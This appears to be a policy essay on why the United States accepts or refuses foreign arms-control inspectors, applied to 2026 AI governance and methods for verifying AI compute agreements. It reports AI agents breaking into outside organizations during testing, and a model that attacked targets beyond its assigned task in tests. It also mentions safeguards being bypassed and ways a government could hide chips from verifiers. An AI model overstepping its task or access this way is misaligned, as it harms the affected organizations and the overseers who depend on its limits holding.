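The model is less helpful for understanding inspections at home because it counts good monitoring among the things that make a treaty safe but includes no cost for opening one's own facilities. A hawkish president's reputation could probably help convince senators that he had not been naive about a rival's promises, but it would do much less to reassure a company that feared losing its secrets to an inspector.

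## Testing the explanations against past cases

Each of the five explanations looks convincing next to its own best example. A fair comparison requires testing all five against the same cases, based on what each predicts about who will object to inspectors, when, and what will happen.

| Explanation | Who objects | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereigntism | Lawyers, senators and officials who reject foreign authority over Americans | In the Senate, or earlier if they hold office | Refusal, or acceptance with constitutional safeguards |
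| Two-thirds rule | A minority of senators | After signature, or earlier if the president expects to lose | Defeat, delay or concessions, although most senators support the treaty |
| Defense establishment | Agencies with secrets at sites inspectors could visit | Before signature | Acceptance, with exemptions for those sites |
| Industry | Companies that would host inspectors | During the talks and before the Senate vote | The terms those companies asked for |
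| Great-power position | The president and his advisers | Before signature | Sensitive sites open only if an equal insists and Washington cannot monitor that country well enough alone; otherwise exemption or refusal |

The next table applies these predictions to six agreements. "Fits" means the result matched the prediction and nothing known about the objectors or their timing contradicts it. "Fails" means something important did not match. "Silent" means the explanation makes no definite prediction for that case, or the record can't be used to test it.

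| Case | Sovereigntism | Two-thirds rule | Defense establishment | Industry | Great-power position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Fails | Silent | Fits | Silent | Fits |
| Chemical convention | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Test ban | Silent | Fails | Fails | Silent | Fails |
| Biological protocol | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Additional Protocol | Fails | Silent | Fits | Silent | Fits |
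| New START | Fails | Fits | Fits | Silent | Fits |

The power explanation fits the most cases, but that count overstates its support. Anyone writing these predictions today knows how the cases ended, and an idea of national advantage is easier to adjust to fit a known outcome than a vote count or a company's stated position.

### The contested marks

All five explanations fit the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does little to distinguish them. The power explanation barely fits, because Congress had to add the president's right to refuse an inspection.

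None of the five explanations accounts for the Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty. The vote is weak evidence about attitudes toward inspectors, the treaty fell short even of a simple majority, let alone the two-thirds it needed, the weapons laboratories supported it, and it would have helped preserve an American lead. The remaining explanations are party loyalty and doubts about the American arsenal, neither of which has much to do with admitting foreign officials.

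Sovereigntism doesn't explain the INF Treaty or New START, since few senators seem to have minded that American voters had no power over Soviet or Russian inspectors. The Additional Protocol is harder to judge. If the problem was international inspectors on American soil, the George W. Bush administration should have resisted the protocol. Instead, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2004) welcomed the Senate's "overwhelming approval". The Foreign Relations Committee had backed the protocol by 19 votes to 0, according to the Arms Control Association.

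Sovereigntists can answer that these inspectors had no real authority. Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, pointed out that a national security exclusion let the United States "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace," Arms Control Today reported. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was building software to help agencies find activities they could withhold before the country's declaration went to the IAEA. Sovereigntists may well be right, but the security agencies wanted that control for their own reasons, so this answer is not separate evidence for sovereigntism.

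### One president, two decisions

Bush's refusal of the biological protocol in 2001 and his support for the Additional Protocol in 2004 are the most useful pair in the table to compare, because the president was the same and both agreements involved international inspectors. An important difference was who could claim an exemption.

The American version of the Additional Protocol matches the model that other countries sign, except for the national security exclusion and an extra right to manage access on security grounds. The United States could insist on both because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes it as a nuclear weapon state, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). Iran does not have that status under the treaty, so it could not claim the same exclusion.

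The Biological Weapons Convention has no such privileged class. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) reports that Pakistan made its support for the protocol depend on a right to refuse challenge investigations on national security grounds. Congress had given the president nearly the same right over chemical inspections in 1998. But if the United States had won that right in the biological protocol, Russia and Iran would have had it too.

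This may help explain why the administration did not try to save the protocol by asking for more exemptions, which the bureaucratic explanation has trouble accounting for. The power explanation accounts for it better, because an exemption is worth most to a country that can deny it to others. But Mahley did not give this reason, and his stated belief that the inspections would not work could have been enough reason to reject the protocol.

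### Reciprocity and legal form

The six cases cannot show whether the legal form of an agreement matters, because five were treaties and the biological protocol would presumably have gone to the Senate as one. They are more informative about reciprocity. The United States accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives American officials no right to inspect anybody. It refused the biological protocol, which would have allowed inspections in Russia, China and Iran, even though Washington suspected all three of having illegal programs. Officials seem to value a right to inspect a rival only when they expect to learn something from the inspections.

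Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. One country might secretly build a weapon, and another has to decide whether to make a deal to prevent it. Without inspectors, a deal can work only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and *k* is what the work costs. *W* is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is what the cheat risks losing. *S* is the value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the other country can use that value to reward compliance. τ is the chance that satellites and spies detect unsuccessful work, and δ makes future gains count for less than present ones.

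Inspectors make violations more likely to be detected, but they may also learn things that would help their own government in a war. If they learn too much, that government may do better by abandoning the deal and using what they learned. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements with inspectors only where satellites and spies are not enough and inspections expose few other secrets.

The INF Treaty fits this explanation well. The missiles it covered were carried on mobile launchers, sometimes at night, so satellites could easily miss them. Negotiators made inspection safer by limiting permanent access to one missile plant on each side. The United States also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

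Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic politics is secondary. In their view, hawks obstruct arms control mainly because neither country can safely accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. If so, the Senate and the sovereigntists matter much less than they appear to. But this does not explain the test ban vote very well, since the American institutions with the most secrets were willing to accept the treaty and the Senate still rejected it.

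Their account of Moscow also gives domestic politics a larger role than their theory does. Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because the inspections under discussion had become more limited, but also because they had stopped believing their generals about the danger. They had decided that the military was resisting inspectors to hide waste and incompetence. How risky an inspection seems to a leader can depend on which officials that leader trusts.

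### When objections begin

Security objections appeared as early as 1951, when, according to Coe and Vaynman, a CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would reveal more American secrets. The report recommended limiting inspections. The INF Treaty already included such limits when Reagan sent it to the Senate. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* assured senators that the terms for short-notice inspections protected sensitive intelligence and defense facilities.

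The Additional Protocol followed the same pattern. While other countries were still negotiating the model agreement, American officials said they wanted the security exclusion. The Defense and Energy departments helped negotiate the American version and the CIA advised them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The negotiators may have been anticipating trouble in the Senate, but the exclusion also followed the formula that Lyndon Johnson had announced in 1967, long before Helms ran the committee.

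The United States tends to add constitutional safeguards after signing a treaty. In April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed the chemical convention, Clinton (1997) announced an agreement to require warrants for involuntary searches of American businesses.

The Senate has also added security limits, so the division is not perfect. Its resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention barred the government from giving the OPCW American intelligence until the CIA's director had set up procedures to protect intelligence sources, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*.

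### The president's party and the secrecy of the sites

On biological weapons, the president's party seems to have affected whether the United States would negotiate. In 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration blocked formal talks, arguing that international inspectors could not verify the ban. The Clinton administration shared that doubt but joined talks, hoping that more openness would deter cheating. George W. Bush rejected the result of those talks six months after taking office.

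The agencies' objections changed less than the decisions did. On the day of the refusal, an unnamed senior official said the concerns were "precisely the same" as under Clinton and that the agencies unanimously agreed on 37 problems with the text (Kellerhals, 2001, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*). He was defending an unpopular decision, so he had a reason to claim Clinton's support. But Koch's testimony in September 2000 partly supports his claim. International Information Programs reported that she conceded the protocol would not give high confidence of detecting militarily significant cheating, though she still thought it worth having.

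Rosenberg blamed mid-level officials, many of them left over from earlier administrations, for shaping Clinton's negotiating positions. If she was right, the objections continued from one president to the next partly because many of the same officials stayed in government.

Officials could agree that a draft was defective and still want a protocol. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, describes two factions in Washington. One wanted to copy the chemical convention, with broad declarations and random inspections. The other wanted few declarations, strong challenge investigations and a small organization. Both wanted a protocol of some kind, so the agencies' dispute does not explain why the new administration settled for none.

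### Whether the companies' position changes the result

Washington File's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) quotes Mahley calling it "incorrect" that drug industry lobbying had decided the matter. An official would probably have said this whether or not it was true. His comments on challenge investigations are more revealing. He told reporters that these were not among the things that gave the United States great difficulty, and that they might have some value if inspectors could aim them at particular suspicions, but he did not think they would work as part of this protocol.

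The drug makers had also accepted challenge investigations, and Ward's second faction wanted a protocol built around them. If the government had taken its policy from industry, it would have proposed that narrower protocol. Rosenberg had heard a rumor that Washington preferred one, but the administration turned to national laws instead. The industry explanation therefore fails on the biological protocol in the table, even though the drug makers had complained about the protocol that the United States refused.

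Government can also shape what companies want. The Federation of American Scientists complained that the Clinton administration had made little effort to recruit leaders of the biological industry the way earlier negotiators had recruited chemical makers. The chemical makers may therefore have supported a treaty partly because officials had already decided to seek one. Their support still helped in the Senate, but they should not get all the credit for the outcome.

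### What six cases cannot show

Six cases are too few to separate five causes, especially when several causes are present in the same case. The cases are also not fully independent, because New START relied on inspection experience that began with the INF Treaty.

All five explanations also focus on causes in the United States, although other governments affected the results. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections made the INF Treaty possible. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. A change of leader in Moscow may therefore explain some of what the table attributes to American power.

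Ward argues that the talks on the biological protocol would have failed even without the American refusal, because every country had to agree. Russia and China opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. China, Pakistan and Iran wanted to go back to an earlier draft with many unresolved disputes. Most countries in the talks had endorsed Tóth's text as a basis for agreement, but that did not commit them to signing it. Ward had represented the United States and wanted to clear it of blame, though much of his evidence comes from papers that other delegations submitted. If he is right, the refusal still shows what Washington wanted, but there might have been no inspectors even if Washington had agreed.

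Some agreements suited the United States so well that its acceptance of them proves little. From 1993 until the Senate considered the Additional Protocol, the IAEA carried out inspections in the United States only at the government's request, and only on nuclear material no longer needed for defense. The administration told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an inspection under the protocol was very unlikely, so senators who voted for it took little risk.

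Finally, a table of agreements leaves out ideas that officials abandoned early. The biological weapons talks that the United States blocked in 1991 are on record because other countries had proposed them at a conference and Washington agreed to a technical study as a compromise. There might be no record of a proposal that the Pentagon rejected in a private meeting, so the table could understate the defense establishment's influence. It could also omit cases in which a president wanted inspectors but gave up because too few senators would have voted for them.

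### Different causes at different stages

The explanations conflict less if each describes a different stage. A president first judges what inspections would reveal about other countries. If inspections seem worthwhile, the security agencies limit where inspectors can go. The Senate then sets terms for inspections at home. The two-thirds rule lets a minority demand those terms, sovereigntist lawyers supply some of the wording, and companies make approval easier or harder.

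If this combined account is right, protections for secret sites should appear during negotiations, and rules on warrants after signature. The United States should seek an exemption when an agency wants to protect a building, and refuse an agreement when officials believe inspections would reveal little. The biological protocol fits this pattern. The United States rejected it even though American negotiators had won loopholes for biodefense, and the official whom Kellerhals quoted thought it had "zero benefits". Exemptions can reduce an agreement's drawbacks, but they cannot make it useful to a government that sees no benefit in it.

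The combined account doesn't fit some past cases. It implies that the president's right to refuse chemical weapons inspections should have come from negotiators, because that right protects secret sites, but Congress added it more than five years after the United States signed the convention. The agencies may have asked Congress for what they had not obtained in the talks, which would fit the account, but this needs evidence, such as a Pentagon request for the provision. The Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty fits even less well. The account can cover it only with the added claim that senators sometimes reject a treaty for reasons unrelated to inspection, which is true but makes the account harder to disprove.

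Two findings would weaken this account more seriously. First, a president might have refused inspections that his own intelligence agencies expected to be informative, even after negotiators had exempted every secret site. That would suggest that sovereigntism can cause refusal on its own. Second, a president might have opened secret military sites to an international agency while expecting to learn nothing in return, which would count against both the power explanation and the bureaucratic one.

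## What Washington and the companies have accepted so far on AI

By early December 2026 the United States had agreed to discuss AI risks with China and to set up a channel for reporting accidents, but not to let foreign inspectors into any American AI company or data center. But British officials already test American AI models with the companies' permission, and European regulators can examine them because the companies want to sell in Europe.

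### The American position at the United Nations

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, Donald Trump called proposals for international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to people who had warned about global warming. In his speech to the Assembly a year earlier, he proposed an AI system to enforce the ban on biological weapons, so he seems to object more to international control of AI than to verification itself.

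Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council the next day that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. "Superintelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Kratsios said "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" and advised other governments to do the same for their own people.

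This resembles the sovereigntist argument about accountability to voters. It would be more persuasive if those representatives had passed legislation. When Kratsios spoke, companies were still voluntarily submitting their most advanced models for government testing.

Kratsios also aimed his statement at a "global regulator", which would presumably write rules as well as check them. Inspectors who only checked rules that Washington had already accepted would have less power, and two countries could inspect each other without any global body. His statement rules out neither arrangement, but nothing he or Trump said suggests they were considering either.

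### The call for a body to verify compliance

Around the time of Trump's speech, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most capable ones). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, the leaders wanted companies to publish safety plans and submit to mandatory testing and outside review. They also wanted governments to report serious incidents to one another.

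The leaders' boldest proposal was for the UN to consider a new body, loosely modeled on the IAEA, that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when an AI system became dangerously capable. Such a body might well send inspectors to AI companies, but asking the UN to consider it doesn't commit anyone to admitting them.

Neither the United States nor China signed, and Britain, India, Japan and South Korea also stayed out. Britain runs one of the world's best-funded government programs for testing AI models, so staying out does not prove that a government opposes oversight. Trump's speech is much better evidence that Washington opposes it.

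Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration's wish to let AI develop without government rules contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. Xi had talked about keeping AI under human control, but the Tribune thought Beijing was happy to sound responsible without giving up any of its own AI capabilities.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled more of the details in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours in New York and Xi then made a state visit to Washington.

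The result was a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither provides for inspections. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

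Recent events had made the need for a channel fairly obvious. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

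A channel of this kind relies on each government to report its own accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share with each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the system. Although the channel would involve no inspections, he thought that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

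Before the two presidents met again in November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That would help prepare for inspections, since inspectors from both countries would have to agree on what makes a model dangerous, but it would not require either government to let the other run the tests.

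Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi had called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

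Bessent described the scope of this inconsistently, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions", a much smaller category. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not make clear which scope is correct, because it contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

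Inspectors would find this promise unusually hard to check. They could watch an officer approve a strike during a demonstration, but the host could change the software after they left. Governments also guard their military command systems more closely than almost anything else, so this subject is one of the least likely to lead to an inspection, even though it is the one on which Trump and Xi came closest to a specific limit.

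The November understanding, like the September one, is at most a political commitment and includes no inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the AFP news agency that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the current relationship would allow.

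The two governments were still competing hard. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new limits among several threats to the improvement in relations.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to deal with import duties and a tariff truce, which expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The summit is not a promising place for a multilateral agreement on inspection either. The United States is the host and had already cut the agenda by July, according to Igor Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for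 Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the center of it.

### British testers and the White House

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, regularly tests leading American models before their public release. The companies take part voluntarily. For its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, the institute used a version with its filters against cyberattacks switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs.

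This is probably the deepest access any foreign government has to American AI models. A foreign official worked with a version ordinary customers never see and found behavior that the public had reason to know about. But the testers examine only the model, and have no right to enter OpenAI's offices, read its training records or count its chips. The company can also stop cooperating at any time.

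The White House has now asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, not to share new models with the British institute until the American government has tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report of a Politico story. An unnamed senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were safe before its partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

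Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a group of American organizations. It promised to work with the government on extending access to partners at home and abroad. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said that his staff could still test some of the world's most capable models before release. His main example was Astra, which the staff may have tested before the White House made its request.

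The official's reason is sensible, because a model that is good at hacking could expose weaknesses in American networks that the government would want to fix first. The request also only delays British access. Still, Britain is one of the closest American allies, and its testers had the companies' consent. A Chinese inspector, or one from an international agency with Chinese members, would surely face stricter conditions.

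### European powers over American models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, does not depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever their makers are based. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

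The Commission starts by asking for documents, under Article 91 of the act. If these do not answer its questions, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, through an online connection or even by examining the source code. Neither article lets officials search a company's premises.

The first requests went out on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Some news reports, including Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026), treated the two sets as one, making the safety inquiry look much larger than it probably was.

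The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for safety information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report. The Commission asked about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

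The requests are not findings of wrongdoing, and the Commission also sent some to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the act, so they had accepted a good deal of European scrutiny before the Commission could punish anyone, presumably because leaving the European market would have cost them more. American chemical exporters saw the Chemical Weapons Convention in roughly the same way.

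The Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If this works, European officials could examine an American model without traveling to the United States. The companies would then worry less about visiting inspectors and more about how the Commission protected their models.

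The Trump administration has disliked European regulation of this kind from the start. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. That objection is somewhat hard to reconcile with Kratsios's speech, in which he told other countries to legislate for their own people. Elected European governments and the European Parliament passed the AI Act to cover products sold to Europeans.

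### The June shutdown

Washington had already shown in June 2026 that it could cut off foreigners' access to an American model almost immediately. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company decided it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until June 30.

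Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent. The letter followed within about a day. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and it is still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad, because Anthropic had tried to restrict the uses of its models and the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk in March. Some people would therefore call the order retaliation, though Rasser says his argument does not depend on that.

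The order's legal basis is doubtful. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the rule that showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. But a customer abroad who types a question into an American model receives an answer, while the model stays on a server in the United States. The *Harvard Law Review* made this point in an analysis that Rasser cites. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

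The shutdown matters for foreign inspectors, though it was not itself an inspection. If the department was right about the law, a foreign official would need a license even to put questions to an American model, let alone examine its weights. The episode also weakens the idea that this administration objects to all government control of AI. The administration used a very strong form of control when it thought a model was dangerous, and it kept the decision with Americans.

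Rasser wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with a permanent agency that would review the security of advanced models. He also suggests that the United States and its allies could eventually recognize each other's reviews. Britain might then accept the American agency's findings instead of running every test itself, which would reduce the number of foreigners who needed access. A country such as China would gain little, because it would have no reason to trust an American agency's findings.

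### What the companies have offered

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the industry's most ambitious offer in an essay on September 12. He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed giving independent evaluators a permanent place inside the companies. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to the news agency ANI.

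An embedded evaluator would have the same kind of access as an employee while a model was in development, according to an interview in The Indian Express with Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology. Before release, the evaluator could test whether the model had reached agreed danger thresholds. Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public, but Zhao said China's rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development. The American companies have offered outside evaluators more access during development than Chinese law requires.

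They have not offered it to foreign governments. Amodei's plan relies on independent third parties, and his essay also proposed measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. A company that worries this much about Chinese theft is unlikely to want an evaluator who reports to Beijing. China's foreign ministry, asked about the essay, complained about people who spread "threat narratives".

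On September 23, Altman and Amodei briefed the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios, within a few hours of his rejecting a global regulator. France had organized the session, and the head of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were also on the program. In a preview, Roytburg described the two executives as asking the UN for nearly the opposite of what Trump wanted. This probably overstated the disagreement over inspection. OpenAI had said only that Altman would discuss safety and the importance of international cooperation, and an executive can favor both without wanting foreign officials in his laboratory.

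Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears behind Amodei's essay overblown. Trump called them a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

Trump nevertheless accepted a form of outside scrutiny soon afterward. On September 29 he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) gives his description of the accord, which is voluntary and which no court could enforce.

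The companies and the White House have therefore both accepted in principle that outsiders should check what happens inside an AI company. The difficulty for a foreign government is that these outsiders do not work for it. An American auditor might find a serious problem and tell only the company's board. Even if the auditor published everything, Beijing would have to trust someone it did not choose, whose audit the company could end.

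Embedded evaluators could still make foreign inspection easier later. A company that has hosted outsiders will know which rooms and files to close to them, as American chemical makers learned from their trial inspections. The evaluators might also develop tests that a foreign inspector could repeat with far less access. Both benefits depend on the companies keeping promises they made only in September.

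### Congress

Some members of Congress have shown more interest than the White House in verifying an agreement with China. On September 23, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democrats urged Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use advanced models. They asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and to discuss ways of verifying that both countries followed the rules, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

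The senators cited the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, some of which brought Soviet inspectors to American sites. But the senators spoke of technical ways to check compliance, which could also mean sensors or chip monitoring, and did not propose that Chinese inspectors visit American companies. Their 17 signatures equal about a quarter of the votes a treaty needs.

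A few days earlier, a group of House Democrats had asked for a sustained dialogue with China. Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. Someone can want both, as Amodei does, but Beijing would probably be more reluctant to open its data centers to a government trying to limit their supply of chips.

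Other proposals in Congress concern American oversight. On September 24 the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. After several years of deadlock, interest in regulating AI is growing in both parties, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of New York Times reporting. Ideas under discussion include independent monitoring of AI systems, limits on new data centers, and a ban on technology that lets AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.

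A law requiring independent monitoring would give American officials a firm right to enter AI companies, which they would need before escorting anyone else inside. It could also specify in advance what visitors may see. Van Hollen doubts such a law will pass soon, and compared the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks.

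## What each explanation predicts for AI inspections

No government appears to have formally asked the United States to open its AI data centers to inspectors. But researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors would do there, and the five explanations imply different American reactions to the tasks that would expose the most secrets.

### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would check that a country had used its declared AI chips as it claimed, and that it had no undeclared chips doing forbidden work. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so universities and small companies would mostly be exempt.

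Counting declared chips is the easiest task, and an inspector can check a random sample. If one in every hundred chips were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one gap about 95 percent of the time. The visit would reveal no code or model weights, but a rival government could still learn from it. According to *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, a monitor could discover how fast a country can gather computing power and which facilities do national security work.

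Most of the search for hidden data centers would be done remotely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists electricity records, customs data on chip shipments, reports from whistleblowers and satellites that detect heat. A government could hide from the satellites by putting its chips underground and pumping the heat into a lake, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the few factories that make them. They also warn that a government could link sites of about 5,000 chips each to train one large model, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites. These methods expose few secrets, but if a tip pointed to a particular building, inspectors would want to enter it. Nobody would have declared the site or prepared it for inspection, and it might belong to an intelligence agency.

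Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. One proposal is to attach devices that measure how much power the chips draw, or that copy the data passing between them, and to check the devices periodically for tampering. Power readings reveal little confidential information but are easy to misread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using such measurements has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in data centers that cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A device that copies the data would be harder to fool, but a spy who obtained its recordings might reconstruct part of a model.

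Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder option that needs no access to code. Inspectors would check that groups of, say, 128 chips had fast connections to each other but very slow ones to anything else. A company could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently combine them for a large training run.

Examining training records would expose far more. Inspectors add up the hours that a data center's chips were available, subtract the hours that verified work accounts for, and check whether the remainder could hide a violation. In three months, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours. If the company can prove how it used 95 percent of them, the other 2.2 million still equal 1,000 chips running continuously. Gaps of that size at several sites could together hide a large project. To test whether a record is genuine, inspectors could repeat part of the training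 in a separate facility that both governments trust and compare the results. They would need the company's code and data, which are among the things a competitor would most like to steal.

Interviews need no new technology, and an engineer may reveal a violation that no device would detect. The value of interviews depends on how many people know about the violation and how well they lie. The company would also worry that honest engineers might reveal a valuable training method while trying to be helpful.

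Equipment could eventually replace many visits, but not soon. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for checking a treaty were the furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to be in enough chips. Work that began today would produce a usable system in 2032 at the earliest. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the United States to speed up the development of verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. Until that technology is ready, an agreement would depend heavily on human inspectors, whom Washington has often been reluctant to admit.

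Better equipment would not remove the worry about secrets either. War on the Rocks notes that an AI system able to spot a forbidden training run in a stream of data could also work out a laboratory's research schedule from the same data. A company would have to consider what a rival might extract years later from data inspectors stored.

### An invented visit

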